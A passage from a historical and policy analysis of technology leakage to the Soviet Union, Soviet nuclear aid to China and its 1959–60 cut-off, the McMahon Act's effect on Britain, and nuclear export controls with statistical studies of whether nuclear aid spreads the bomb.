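| McMahon, 1984 | About 70% | Most significant military-related items; KGB and GRU only |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | 60–70% | All VPK requirements fully met |
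| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | About 90% | Acquisitions the Soviets judged most significant |

According to all of these figures, intelligence services did most of the collecting, but the figures probably draw on overlapping evidence, so their agreement adds little confidence. Both 1982 statements included overt collection, so 75% is not the share that the Soviets stole. The 75% also covers only items that came from the West, so it does not show how much of Soviet military technology came from there.

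The 1985 white paper gives the second estimate, that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It attributes this to more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some bought legally and some smuggled, which covered every stage from preparing silicon to testing finished chips. It gives no method for measuring the lead and no estimate of how far Soviet industry would have advanced without the equipment.

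The Pentagon published the paper, but the CIA may have written it. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis, sent out a copy with a note saying that it did not name the organization that prepared it, but that the recipient might "find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). If so, the CIA's estimate a year later that Soviet semiconductors were eight to nine years behind reflected a disagreement within the agency. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, who wrote that the Soviet Union trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years.

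The evidence that Western samples shaped what the Soviets built is firmer. One Soviet microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified copy of Intel's 8080A, down to the part number. But the white paper warned that copying might soon run into problems, because more complex chips would take much more time and more sophisticated Western equipment to duplicate, which would widen the overall gap. The Western equipment they acquired very likely helped Soviet chipmaking, especially for weapons, but the claim that it saved about six years is much less certain.

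### The Bryant grinders

In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines from Bryant Grinder that could grind small, precise bearings in large numbers. The Nixon administration had approved the sale. A missile steers by gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure its rotation and changes in speed. Friction or wobble in their bearings produces small errors that grow over a long flight, so accurate missiles need very precise bearings. The Soviet bearing industry had lagged far behind the West's through the 1950s and into the 1960s. After the purchase, the next generation of Soviet missiles was markedly more accurate.

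The CIA's account of the grinder sale, in the Congressional Research Service collection, was more qualified than that of critics, who treated it as a plain case of arming the enemy. The CIA thought Western technology had almost certainly sped up the improvement in accuracy, and that the grinders let the Soviets mass-produce precision bearings sooner than they could have alone. But several other countries sold similar machines with lower output, and a few machines of any make would have met all the missile designers' needs. The Soviets could probably also have made the bearings with their own grinders, over a longer period, by discarding an abnormally high share of them.

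An American refusal would therefore have achieved little unless the other suppliers also refused, and even then it would have caused only a delay of unknown length. A missile program can work with a high rejection rate because it needs few bearings and has first claim on resources. Still, the National Academies panel cited the grinders as keystone equipment, since a few of them could produce a large supply of parts.

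### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the propellers

In 1980 Soviet buyers sought machines in Japan that could cut quieter submarine propellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor. CoCom's rules barred members from selling them such machines. Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

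The April 1981 contract covered four milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes them as two storeys high, more than 220 tonnes each, and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. Each could control movement along nine axes at once, which let the cutter follow a blade's complex curves. Rough or uneven blades disturb the water and make noise that sonar can pick up, so smoother blades make a submarine harder to find.

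Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms firm, supplied the computer controls at the Soviets' insistence. The Soviets installed all the machines at the Baltic factory in Leningrad, two by December 1983 and the others later.

The sale became a public scandal in 1987. Lawyers hired by Toshiba concluded that top executives at Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorized it. A three-year time limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had run out, so a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives over parts and software they had supplied afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the court fined the company about $15,700, which was roughly a thousandth of the contract's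 value.

The $30 billion damage estimate seems to have come from Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a congressman told Japan's trade minister that the US Navy would need 30 more submarines, at $1 billion each, to regain its advantage. Merton instead traces the figure to a "hyperbolic" claim that the entire American nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. He also puts the sanctions on Toshiba at $30 billion, which must be a mistake, since the company's worldwide annual sales were $13 billion.

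Under either explanation, the figure is the price of one expensive remedy. The Navy might have recovered part of its advantage more cheaply with better sonar, for example. The figure also rests on the assumption that one sale caused the whole loss. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment for the work, and the 1985 white paper lists a Western acoustic analyzer that the GRU had obtained for quieting submarines. But Toshiba had an obvious interest in making its claim, and the Soviets are unlikely to have paid $17 million for machines they did not need. The sale probably did real harm, but nobody has shown how much of the quieting it caused.

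### Flawed goods and the pipeline story

The Farewell documents gave Washington a way to exploit the leaks. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the United States supply items on the Soviet shopping list, altered so that they would look genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

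Casey and Reagan approved the operation, which the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI ran with help from American companies. Weiss wrote that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defense. Weiss was well placed to know about the operation, but he was also judging his own idea, and he gave no figures for the damage.

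His article does not mention a pipeline explosion. That story comes from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who joined the National Security Council in January 1982. *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a Moscow Times preview of the book, reports Reed's claim that the CIA planted faulty control software for a Siberian gas pipeline. He said that after a delay, the software raised the pressure until the joints and welds failed. He called the result the most monumental non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space and dated it to the summer of 1982.

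That timing is tight because Casey heard the proposal only in January. Within months, the CIA would have had to prepare the software and get it to Soviet buyers, who would then have had to install it and run it until the delay had passed. Weiss was willing to describe flawed turbines on a pipeline, so he had no evident reason to leave out an explosion that would have been the operation's greatest success, unless it was still secret in 1996. Reed said the CIA had cleared him to publish the details, but clearance does not confirm that they were true. Weiss's article is reasonable evidence for the flawed turbines, but the explosion remains unproven.

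Western governments also used Vetrov's list of names to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss claimed that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". This seems too strong, because the GRU lost fewer people and had met between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several key weapons industries. In July 1986, American officials also uncovered another shipment of computers worth tens of millions of dollars, apparently on its way to the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities had executed Vetrov in 1983, after he killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park and investigators then discovered his spying.

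### What leakage did to the danger

Leakage shortened whatever delay the embargo caused, probably most in weapons, because the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) directed collectors toward military needs. Leakage also made Soviet programs harder to see, because smugglers hid information that Western governments would have received in license applications.

The shopping list partly made up for this by showing the West what the Soviet Union could not yet make. In the late 1970s, three Soviet ministries ranked memory components for a cruise missile's computer among their most critical needs. Western analysts could infer from this request that the Soviets were working on long-range cruise missiles, and where they were stuck. Such knowledge can reduce danger if it replaces a worst-case guess about the enemy's strength. But it came from one defector, and through the 1970s most American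 officials did not know that the Soviet Union had a program to collect Western technology on a large scale.

Giving faulty equipment to a nuclear-armed state was risky. Reed recalled that American air defense officers who saw signs of the pipeline blast feared they were seeing a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation, until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry. Even if that scare never happened, altered chips in Soviet military equipment could have failed during a crisis, and Soviet commanders might have mistaken the malfunction for an attack.

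## Cutting off an ally: Soviet nuclear aid to China and American aid to Britain

In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China much of what it needed to build an atomic bomb, but it ended this aid in 1959 and 1960. The United States had stopped sharing its nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946. China and Britain both went on to build the bomb. Britain and the United States were exchanging weapon designs again by 1958, while China and the Soviet Union came close to war in 1969.

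### Why the Soviet Union helped

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) reconstructs the history of Soviet nuclear aid to China from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. When Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao Zedong said he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. Khrushchev was surprised. He answered that Soviet weapons already protected China and that Mao should spend the money on economic growth, but he offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia think he made even this offer because he was still competing to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao's support.

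Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons to help China. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, examined two letters signed by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. The first, from April 1954, proposed sending China a reactor and particle accelerators to counter American cooperation with West European scientists. It noted that the equipment could yield at most five grams of plutonium a day. That is less than two kilograms a year, while the Nagasaki bomb used about six. The second letter mentioned the uranium deposits in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two explanations are compatible, since the officials had a plan ready when Khrushchev needed something to offer Mao.

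The early aid was civilian. In 1955 the two governments agreed to search for uranium together, and the Soviet Union promised China a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. From 1956 leading Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid 20% of the institute's costs. Mao treated this aid as the start of a weapons program. In January 1955, days before the first agreement, the Chinese leadership had approved a secret plan to build an atomic bomb.

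Khrushchev agreed to help with weapons only after another crisis at home. In June 1957 he defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and in early July he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's backing, which Mao gave. Within three weeks Moscow said it was willing to help with China's new weapons, and on October 15 the two governments signed an agreement. The Soviet Union promised to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium gas needed to start enrichment, and sample missiles. A second agreement, in September 1958, set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the main projects.

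Moscow still held a good deal back. In the summer of 1958 Soviet bomb designers lectured in China, but each could discuss only the part of a 1951 design that he had worked on. Soviet leaders refused to share anything newer. The R-2 missile they sent was descended from the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. A Soviet general training Chinese missile crews had orders to discuss only equipment that China already had. Khrushchev later said of the Chinese that "we kept no secrets from them", which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration.

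### From a warning to a withdrawal

On August 23, 1958, China began shelling Jinmen, a Taiwan-held island just off the Chinese coast. Mao had not consulted Moscow. During the crisis Khrushchev twice declared publicly that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China, so he accepted some risk of nuclear war over an operation he had not known about.

A quarrel over a missile worsened relations between the Soviet Union and China. Taiwanese aircraft fired several American Sidewinder missiles, and one landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it. The Chinese first ignored the request, then said they were still studying the missile, and months later handed it over badly reassembled and missing its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of materials on the R-12, an intermediate-range missile, and decided not to send the teaching bomb.

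Soviet officials stalled for months. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for the model, then declared the storeroom inadequate, then approved an improved one. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. It promised to revisit the question in two years and argued that China would lose nothing, since China would need at least that long to produce material for a bomb.

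The test ban talks did take place, but Shen and Xia put more weight on Jinmen and the missile. They also describe the letter as a warning rather than a break. In February 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed to sell China designs and equipment for five types of naval vessel, and that September it assigned six more specialists to Chinese defense institutes. Moscow began to slow all its aid only after Khrushchev and Mao quarreled in person in October 1959. It recalled the staff of the main atomic research institute in June 1960, and by August 23 the last specialists in the nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, though a few left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

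### What China had and what it lacked

The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete, and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The table combines accounts from Shen and Xia, Ichikawa, and *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of American policy toward the Chinese program.

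| Area | In China by August 1960 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 260 Chinese with training in nuclear engineering and design, besides the physicists from Dubna | Mastery of several key processes |
| Research | A 7-megawatt reactor and a cyclotron, both working since 1958 | Further research equipment |
| Enrichment | A largely built plant at Lanzhou | Soviet installers, and advanced technology for the plant's barriers |
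| Plutonium | Plans and the first foundations of a production reactor | The reactor's key components, and a reprocessing plant |
| Bomb design | Lectures on the 1951 Soviet design | The teaching bomb and its blueprints |
| Missiles | R-2 and air-defense missiles, with trained crews | The R-12 |

Trained people were probably the most valuable part of Soviet aid, though estimates of their number vary. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in his ministry, while Russian sources count 640 in the whole nuclear program. The Institute of Physics in Beijing had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in May 1957. By November 1959 it had 6,000, according to the same accounts, but that figure must surely include technicians and other staff. Soviet industry had often wasted the Western equipment it bought. China had a much weaker industrial base, but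 its program had first claim on the country's scientists, and the Soviets sent teachers with the machines. China launched its first short-range ballistic missile in November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet nuclear specialists left.

The Lanzhou plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method of enrichment than the centrifuge. Pumps push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, pass through each one slightly more easily. Accounts differ on how far the Soviets had got with the plant. Ichikawa quotes China's official history, which describes it as basically complete when the aid ended. Shen and Xia cite two Chinese scholars, Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, who list the plant and its barriers among the areas where Moscow did not transfer advanced technology. Both accounts could be right if the Soviets delivered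 ordinary machinery and kept back their best technology.

Ichikawa thinks the uneven state of the projects partly explains why China's first bomb used uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly ready, while the plutonium reactor was little more than a hole with some concrete in it. Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant themselves, and the research institute near Beijing made ten tons of the uranium gas it needed. The plant produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. On October 16 of that year, China exploded a uranium-235 bomb at Lop Nur, in its western desert.

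China tested a hydrogen bomb on June 17, 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), China's weapons institute began work on atomic bomb design in early 1960, and Liu Jie, the minister in charge, was already thinking about how to develop a hydrogen bomb.

### Whether the cut-off delayed the bomb

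The cut-off very likely delayed the bomb, but nobody has measured by how much. In their letter of June 1959, the Soviets estimated that China was at least two years from producing bomb material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. China had the material in January 1964, about two and a half years later. The cut-off can't explain the whole gap, because large projects usually run late and the catastrophic famine of 1959 to 1961 would have slowed construction even with Soviet engineers on the site. But Chinese engineers often had to start projects over because they had not yet mastered the key technology. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

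China still beat its own schedule. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge to plan on taking eight years to develop the bomb without help. They needed a little over five. Zhou's ministry may have set a cautious target, since it planned to have bombs in stock after eight years, not just to test one.

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal of the teaching bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese program and left Moscow with no leverage. It did come too late to stop the program, since by June 1959 China had a working reactor, thousands of trained staff, a partly built enrichment plant and notes from the lectures on bomb design. Withholding the teaching bomb then hurt China less than withholding the enrichment plant would have in 1957. The end of aid still affected the program, as the unfinished projects show. Shen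 and Xia conclude that it was a serious setback, but also that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier agreements.

Chinese histories often say that Soviet betrayal strengthened the country's resolve. The program's leaders code-named the first bomb 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. Shen and Xia say only that the cut-off "may even have reinforced" Mao's determination. Plenty of evidence shows that he already had it. At the January 1955 meeting he said that China could succeed even if it had to work alone. In October 1956 Nie Rongzhen, who directed the missile program, promised to go ahead "with or without" Soviet aid. The method changed in 1959. Zhou told the ministry to drop less urgent work and called on the rest of the economy to support the bomb. In November Nie recommended relying mainly on China's own efforts and secondarily on foreign help.

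The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists made a much larger claim, repeatedly saying they had saved China at least 15 years. The article rejects this, citing Liu and Liu on how much the Soviets left out, and argues that the aid was a hindrance in the longer run. Liu and Liu found, for example, that China had to solve design, process and equipment problems on its own to build its nuclear fuel element plant.

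Both sides have an interest in the answer. Soviet officials wanted credit for the bomb. Liu and Liu worked at a Chinese military university, and the official history that Ichikawa criticizes also stresses self-reliance. The evidence suggests that Soviet aid saved China several years, and that China lost a year or more of that gain when the aid ended. If the aid had saved fifteen years, China would not have tested its first bomb until 1979 without it. That is hard to believe of a country that developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly, although designing a weapon usually takes less time than building the industry to fuel it. The claim that the aid was a hindrance is also hard to accept, because the uranium in the 1964 bomb came from a plant that Soviet engineers had helped to design and equip.

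### American plans to attack the program

The Sino-Soviet break made China's program easier to attack. Before Moscow recalled its engineers in July 1960, a raid on Lanzhou could have killed some of them. By 1963 American officials were asking whether Moscow might approve of a raid, or even join in.

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would threaten the American position in Asia. According to William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as mere talk. Burr and Richelson use declassified documents to show that the discussions went beyond talk, though historians still disagree about how serious Kennedy was about a strike.

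In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, ranging from diplomacy and propaganda to blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The covering memorandum called overt force unrealistic, but said that Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly accepting the ban. In May, Bundy proposed to discuss the problem privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who declined. Kennedy then told his envoy to the July test ban talks in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since those who lacked them shouted the loudest.

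Khrushchev would not help Washington destroy China's nuclear program, although he had stopped aiding it. Burr and Richelson suggest that he still hoped to repair relations with Beijing and could not risk being caught plotting with Washington against a Communist state.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

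Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis in April 1964. He thought a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might keep Japan from building one too. But he estimated that it would delay China by only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground and with better air defenses. The United States might also miss some targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson expected a nuclear China to be cautious, because American forces could reach it and it could not reach the United States. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had underrated the danger, since losing even two or three large cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought Johnson had underrated the effect on other countries that might want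 the bomb.

Rathjens had a point about the stakes, but an attack was unlikely to work because the intelligence was so poor. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first tests of the other nuclear powers had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, and it became a favorite proposed target. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" some three months after it had begun to produce weapons-grade uranium. A raid on Baotou might have missed Lanzhou, the one plant making material for the bomb.

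The cut-off may have contributed to this mistake, since it stalled the plutonium route that the Americans were looking for. The larger cause was Chinese secrecy, which was just as strict while the Soviets were there. Soviet advisers gave Moscow access to the program that Washington never had, and Moscow gave up most of that access when it recalled them.

On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than launching an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed. They kept the option of bombing China's nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also decided to approach Moscow again. Ten days later Bundy spoke to the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, who told him that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter to either superpower. After the test, the United States turned to trade controls to keep advanced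 equipment out of the Chinese program.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

The Soviet Union soon had more reason than the United States to fear Chinese weapons. In September 1964, after Mao had raised old claims to Soviet territory in the Far East, Khrushchev warned that Moscow would defend its borders with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Burr and Richelson call this the first Soviet nuclear threat against China. In May 1965 Zhou told Chinese officials to prepare for a possible American strike on the nuclear sites, joined by the Soviet Union.

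Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in March 1969, and in August Moscow threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Nobody has established whether the Soviet leaders meant it or only wanted to frighten Beijing into talks. Mao took the danger seriously. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) describes a directive, drafted under his supervision, ordering the army to prepare for "an early war, a large-scale war, and a nuclear war". The Chinese and Soviet premiers met in September, and border talks began the following month.

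Earlier aid made this crisis worse in one respect. Soviet specialists had helped choose the sites of many Chinese plants, so Moscow knew where they were. According to the American Nuclear Museum, China feared an attack on these sites after the split and built a secret weapons design facility elsewhere. When a supplier turns hostile, it already knows which sites to target, so the recipient has good reason to move and hide what it can. Doing so makes the program harder for everyone to see.

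The cut-off was only one cause of the rivalry. Khrushchev ended the aid because he and Mao already disagreed about Taiwan, the risk of nuclear war and relations with the West. At a conference in Moscow in November 1957, Mao had said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Shen and Xia note that the remark shocked Khrushchev but did not interrupt the aid. A publication from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes how Soviet diplomats collected similar Chinese remarks after the specialists went home in 1960, when Moscow had to justify its decision.

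Still, the withdrawal gave Beijing another grievance and removed one of its last reasons to listen to Moscow. Soviet aid had done little to restrain China, but it had secured some diplomatic support. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* points out that China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pursuing its own bomb. In 1958 China did not answer a Soviet request to support a ban on testing and producing nuclear weapons. When Moscow asked for its view of nuclear proliferation in 1959, China replied that it expected the Soviet Union to deliver the promised equipment. After 1960 Moscow had no aid left to withhold. It signed the partial test ban treaty in 1963, which China denounced before testing a bomb the following year.

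With more patience, the Soviet Union might have kept some influence over China by finishing the civilian projects and continuing to delay on the bomb. That would also have strengthened an ally that had just drawn it into a confrontation with the United States without asking, and Khrushchev could reasonably want to avoid arming such an ally. China became a cautious nuclear power, much as Robert Johnson had predicted, with a small arsenal and no attacks on its neighbors under nuclear cover. But Khrushchev could not know that in 1959. Nor did having the hydrogen bomb keep China from fighting the Soviet Union on their border in 1969.

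### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain had a stronger claim to American help than China had to Soviet help, because British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb. They joined under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which each government also promised not to use the weapon without the other's consent. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war.

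These agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The law, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, prohibited the government from sharing information on nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain.

The British government reacted much as the Chinese government did later. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain must have its own bomb with a Union Jack on top, according to an official who was there. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build one. Britain had no American blueprints, but it had people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, including the physicist William Penney, who led the design team. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October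 1952, six years after the act, and a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in 1957.

The break was never complete. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States have a larger share of the uranium the two countries bought jointly from the Belgian Congo. In return it got technical exchanges on a limited range of subjects. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked in both countries' programs, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which set back talks on wider cooperation.

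The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 persuaded Washington that it needed to pool scientific resources with its allies. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement in July. The McMahon Act had pushed Britain to build the bomb that now made it eligible for American help again.

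### Why the two cut-offs ended differently

After losing aid, Britain and China each kept the knowledge they had gained, gave the bomb priority over other needs and tested one within about six years. Neither cut-off prevented the ally from becoming an independent nuclear power. The two cases differed mostly in what the partners wanted from each other apart from the bomb.

Britain and the United States faced the same enemy, the Soviet Union. American bombers began to use British bases in 1948, and both countries helped to found NATO the following year. A British bomb added to the force facing the Soviet Union, so Washington could regard it as wasteful duplication but hardly as a threat. China and the Soviet Union also shared an enemy, the United States, but they disagreed about how much risk to run in confronting it. They also disputed their long border and competed to lead the Communist world.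 A Chinese bomb gave Mao more freedom to act against Soviet wishes, and China could strike Soviet territory with it before it could strike American territory.

The reason for each cut-off also mattered. Congress passed a law to protect secrets that applied to every country, and British leaders could resent it without concluding that Washington wanted to punish them. Congress could also amend the law when circumstances changed. Khrushchev refused to help China because of what China had done. The following summer he also withdrew Soviet advisers from the rest of the Chinese economy, which Chinese leaders saw as an attempt to force them into line. Restoring Soviet aid would have required either Khrushchev or Mao to back down in a personal quarrel.

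The manner of the cut-off probably had a limited effect. The United States and Britain would probably have resumed cooperation after almost any quarrel over secrets, and a gentler Soviet refusal would not have settled the disputes with China over Taiwan or the border. But renewed cooperation did give Washington back some of its lost influence over Britain. After 1958 Britain based some of its warheads on American designs, and in 1962 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, so its deterrent came to depend on a country whose help it had earlier managed without. China built its own missiles, and the Soviet Union never regained a say in their number or targets.

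## Nuclear export controls and the spread of the bomb

The Soviet Union could cut off China by itself because China had nowhere else to buy. By the 1970s, a buyer refused by one government could often turn to another, so a refusal had little effect unless other suppliers refused too. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, lists Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden as early suppliers with few qualms about selling nuclear technology, even over American and Soviet objections. Italy, West Germany, China and others had joined the market by the mid-1970s.

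### How the supplier controls arose

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, set the first general rule for nuclear exports. Its export clause bars members from sending nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. The treaty did not list this equipment, so an informal group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee, which included the United States and the Soviet Union, published a list in 1974.

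This was called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. It does not ban sales. To export heavy water, for example, a company applies to its own government for a license. Because heavy water is on the list, officials ask the buyer's government to promise not to use it for nuclear explosives, to let the IAEA inspect, and to impose the same conditions if it resells. An ordinary industrial pump isn't on the list, so the company can sell it without these promises. The original list left a large gap because it didn't cover many parts that work in a centrifuge but also have other uses.

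India exposed another gap in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device without having joined the treaty. It had produced the plutonium in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied with American help, and separated it using American reprocessing technology. Gheorghe describes how Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian program, played suppliers against each other. In 1955 he accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans about the many benefits Moscow could provide. Each superpower wanted to make the sale partly because it feared the other would do too little to prevent an Indian bomb. India refused international safeguards and made its own arrangements with each supplier.

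In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main suppliers together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France, which had not signed the NPT, and West Germany resisted but gave in to pressure. The group's guidelines, adopted in January 1976, asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them, and required inspections of any they did sell. Members could still sell reactors under safeguards, because a reactor's plutonium cannot be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant separates it.

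After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had built a secret nuclear weapons program with foreign help, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) added a second control list, covering dual-use goods. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales, so buyers had to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, including those they had built themselves. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government still issues its own licenses. According to Gheorghe, China has undermined one of the main rules by supplying Pakistan, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

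### What the statistical studies found

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether nuclear aid helps countries get weapons. He counted only "sensitive" aid, meaning help with designing or building a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received such aid between 1945 and 2000, starting with China in 1958. His data have one observation per year for each of 156 countries. He used a hazard model to estimate how receiving aid changes the risk that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year, holding constant income, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade.

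In this model, a coefficient of *b* multiplies the yearly risk by *e* to the power *b*. Kroenig's estimate for sensitive aid was 2.093, which makes the risk about 8.1 times as high. But the standard error was 0.641, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 times to 28 times.

The range is wide because there are so few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive aid. Kroenig acknowledges in a note that the result holds if he drops any one of the three but loses statistical significance if he drops any two. Decisions about what counts as aid therefore also matter a good deal. Kroenig does not list India as a recipient, despite the American technology in its reprocessing plant. He attributes Egypt's failure to get the bomb to a lack of substantial help, but his table records French reprocessing aid to Egypt in 1980.

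In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. He applies this even to training scientists and supplying reactors, because the knowledge gained makes a weapons program easier to start if a threat appears later.

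Kroenig found no such effect when he added help with building reactors to his own model. Countries that had received it were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. The two studies measure different things, since a cooperation agreement may never lead to a reactor, and a country can sign many agreements. Kroenig and other scholars also replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) offers a reason civilian programs might not lead to weapons. They give a country technical skills, but they also attract outside scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging, because its reactors need foreign fuel and parts.

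The IAEA gives technical aid as well as carrying out inspections. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which Gheorghe cites, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. But a government planning a weapons program would have good reason to request such aid, so the association could arise even if the aid made no difference.

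### Why the effect of aid is hard to isolate

All three studies have the same problem, which is that states that want bombs look for help. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 want the bomb, and half of those 10 will get it with or without help. Eight of the 10 obtain aid, as do 12 of the other 90. Four of the 20 aided countries then get the bomb, or 20%, compared with one of the 80 unaided countries, or 1.25%. Aid appears to multiply the risk by 16, although it has no effect in this example.

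Kroenig addressed this partly by looking only at the 18 countries with weapons programs. The estimated increase in risk fell from 711% to 338%, which suggests that some of the larger figure reflected the desire for a bomb. He also matched aided countries with unaided ones that had similar incomes, industry and rivalries, which raised the estimate to nearly 13 times the risk. But matching can account only for measured characteristics, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb.

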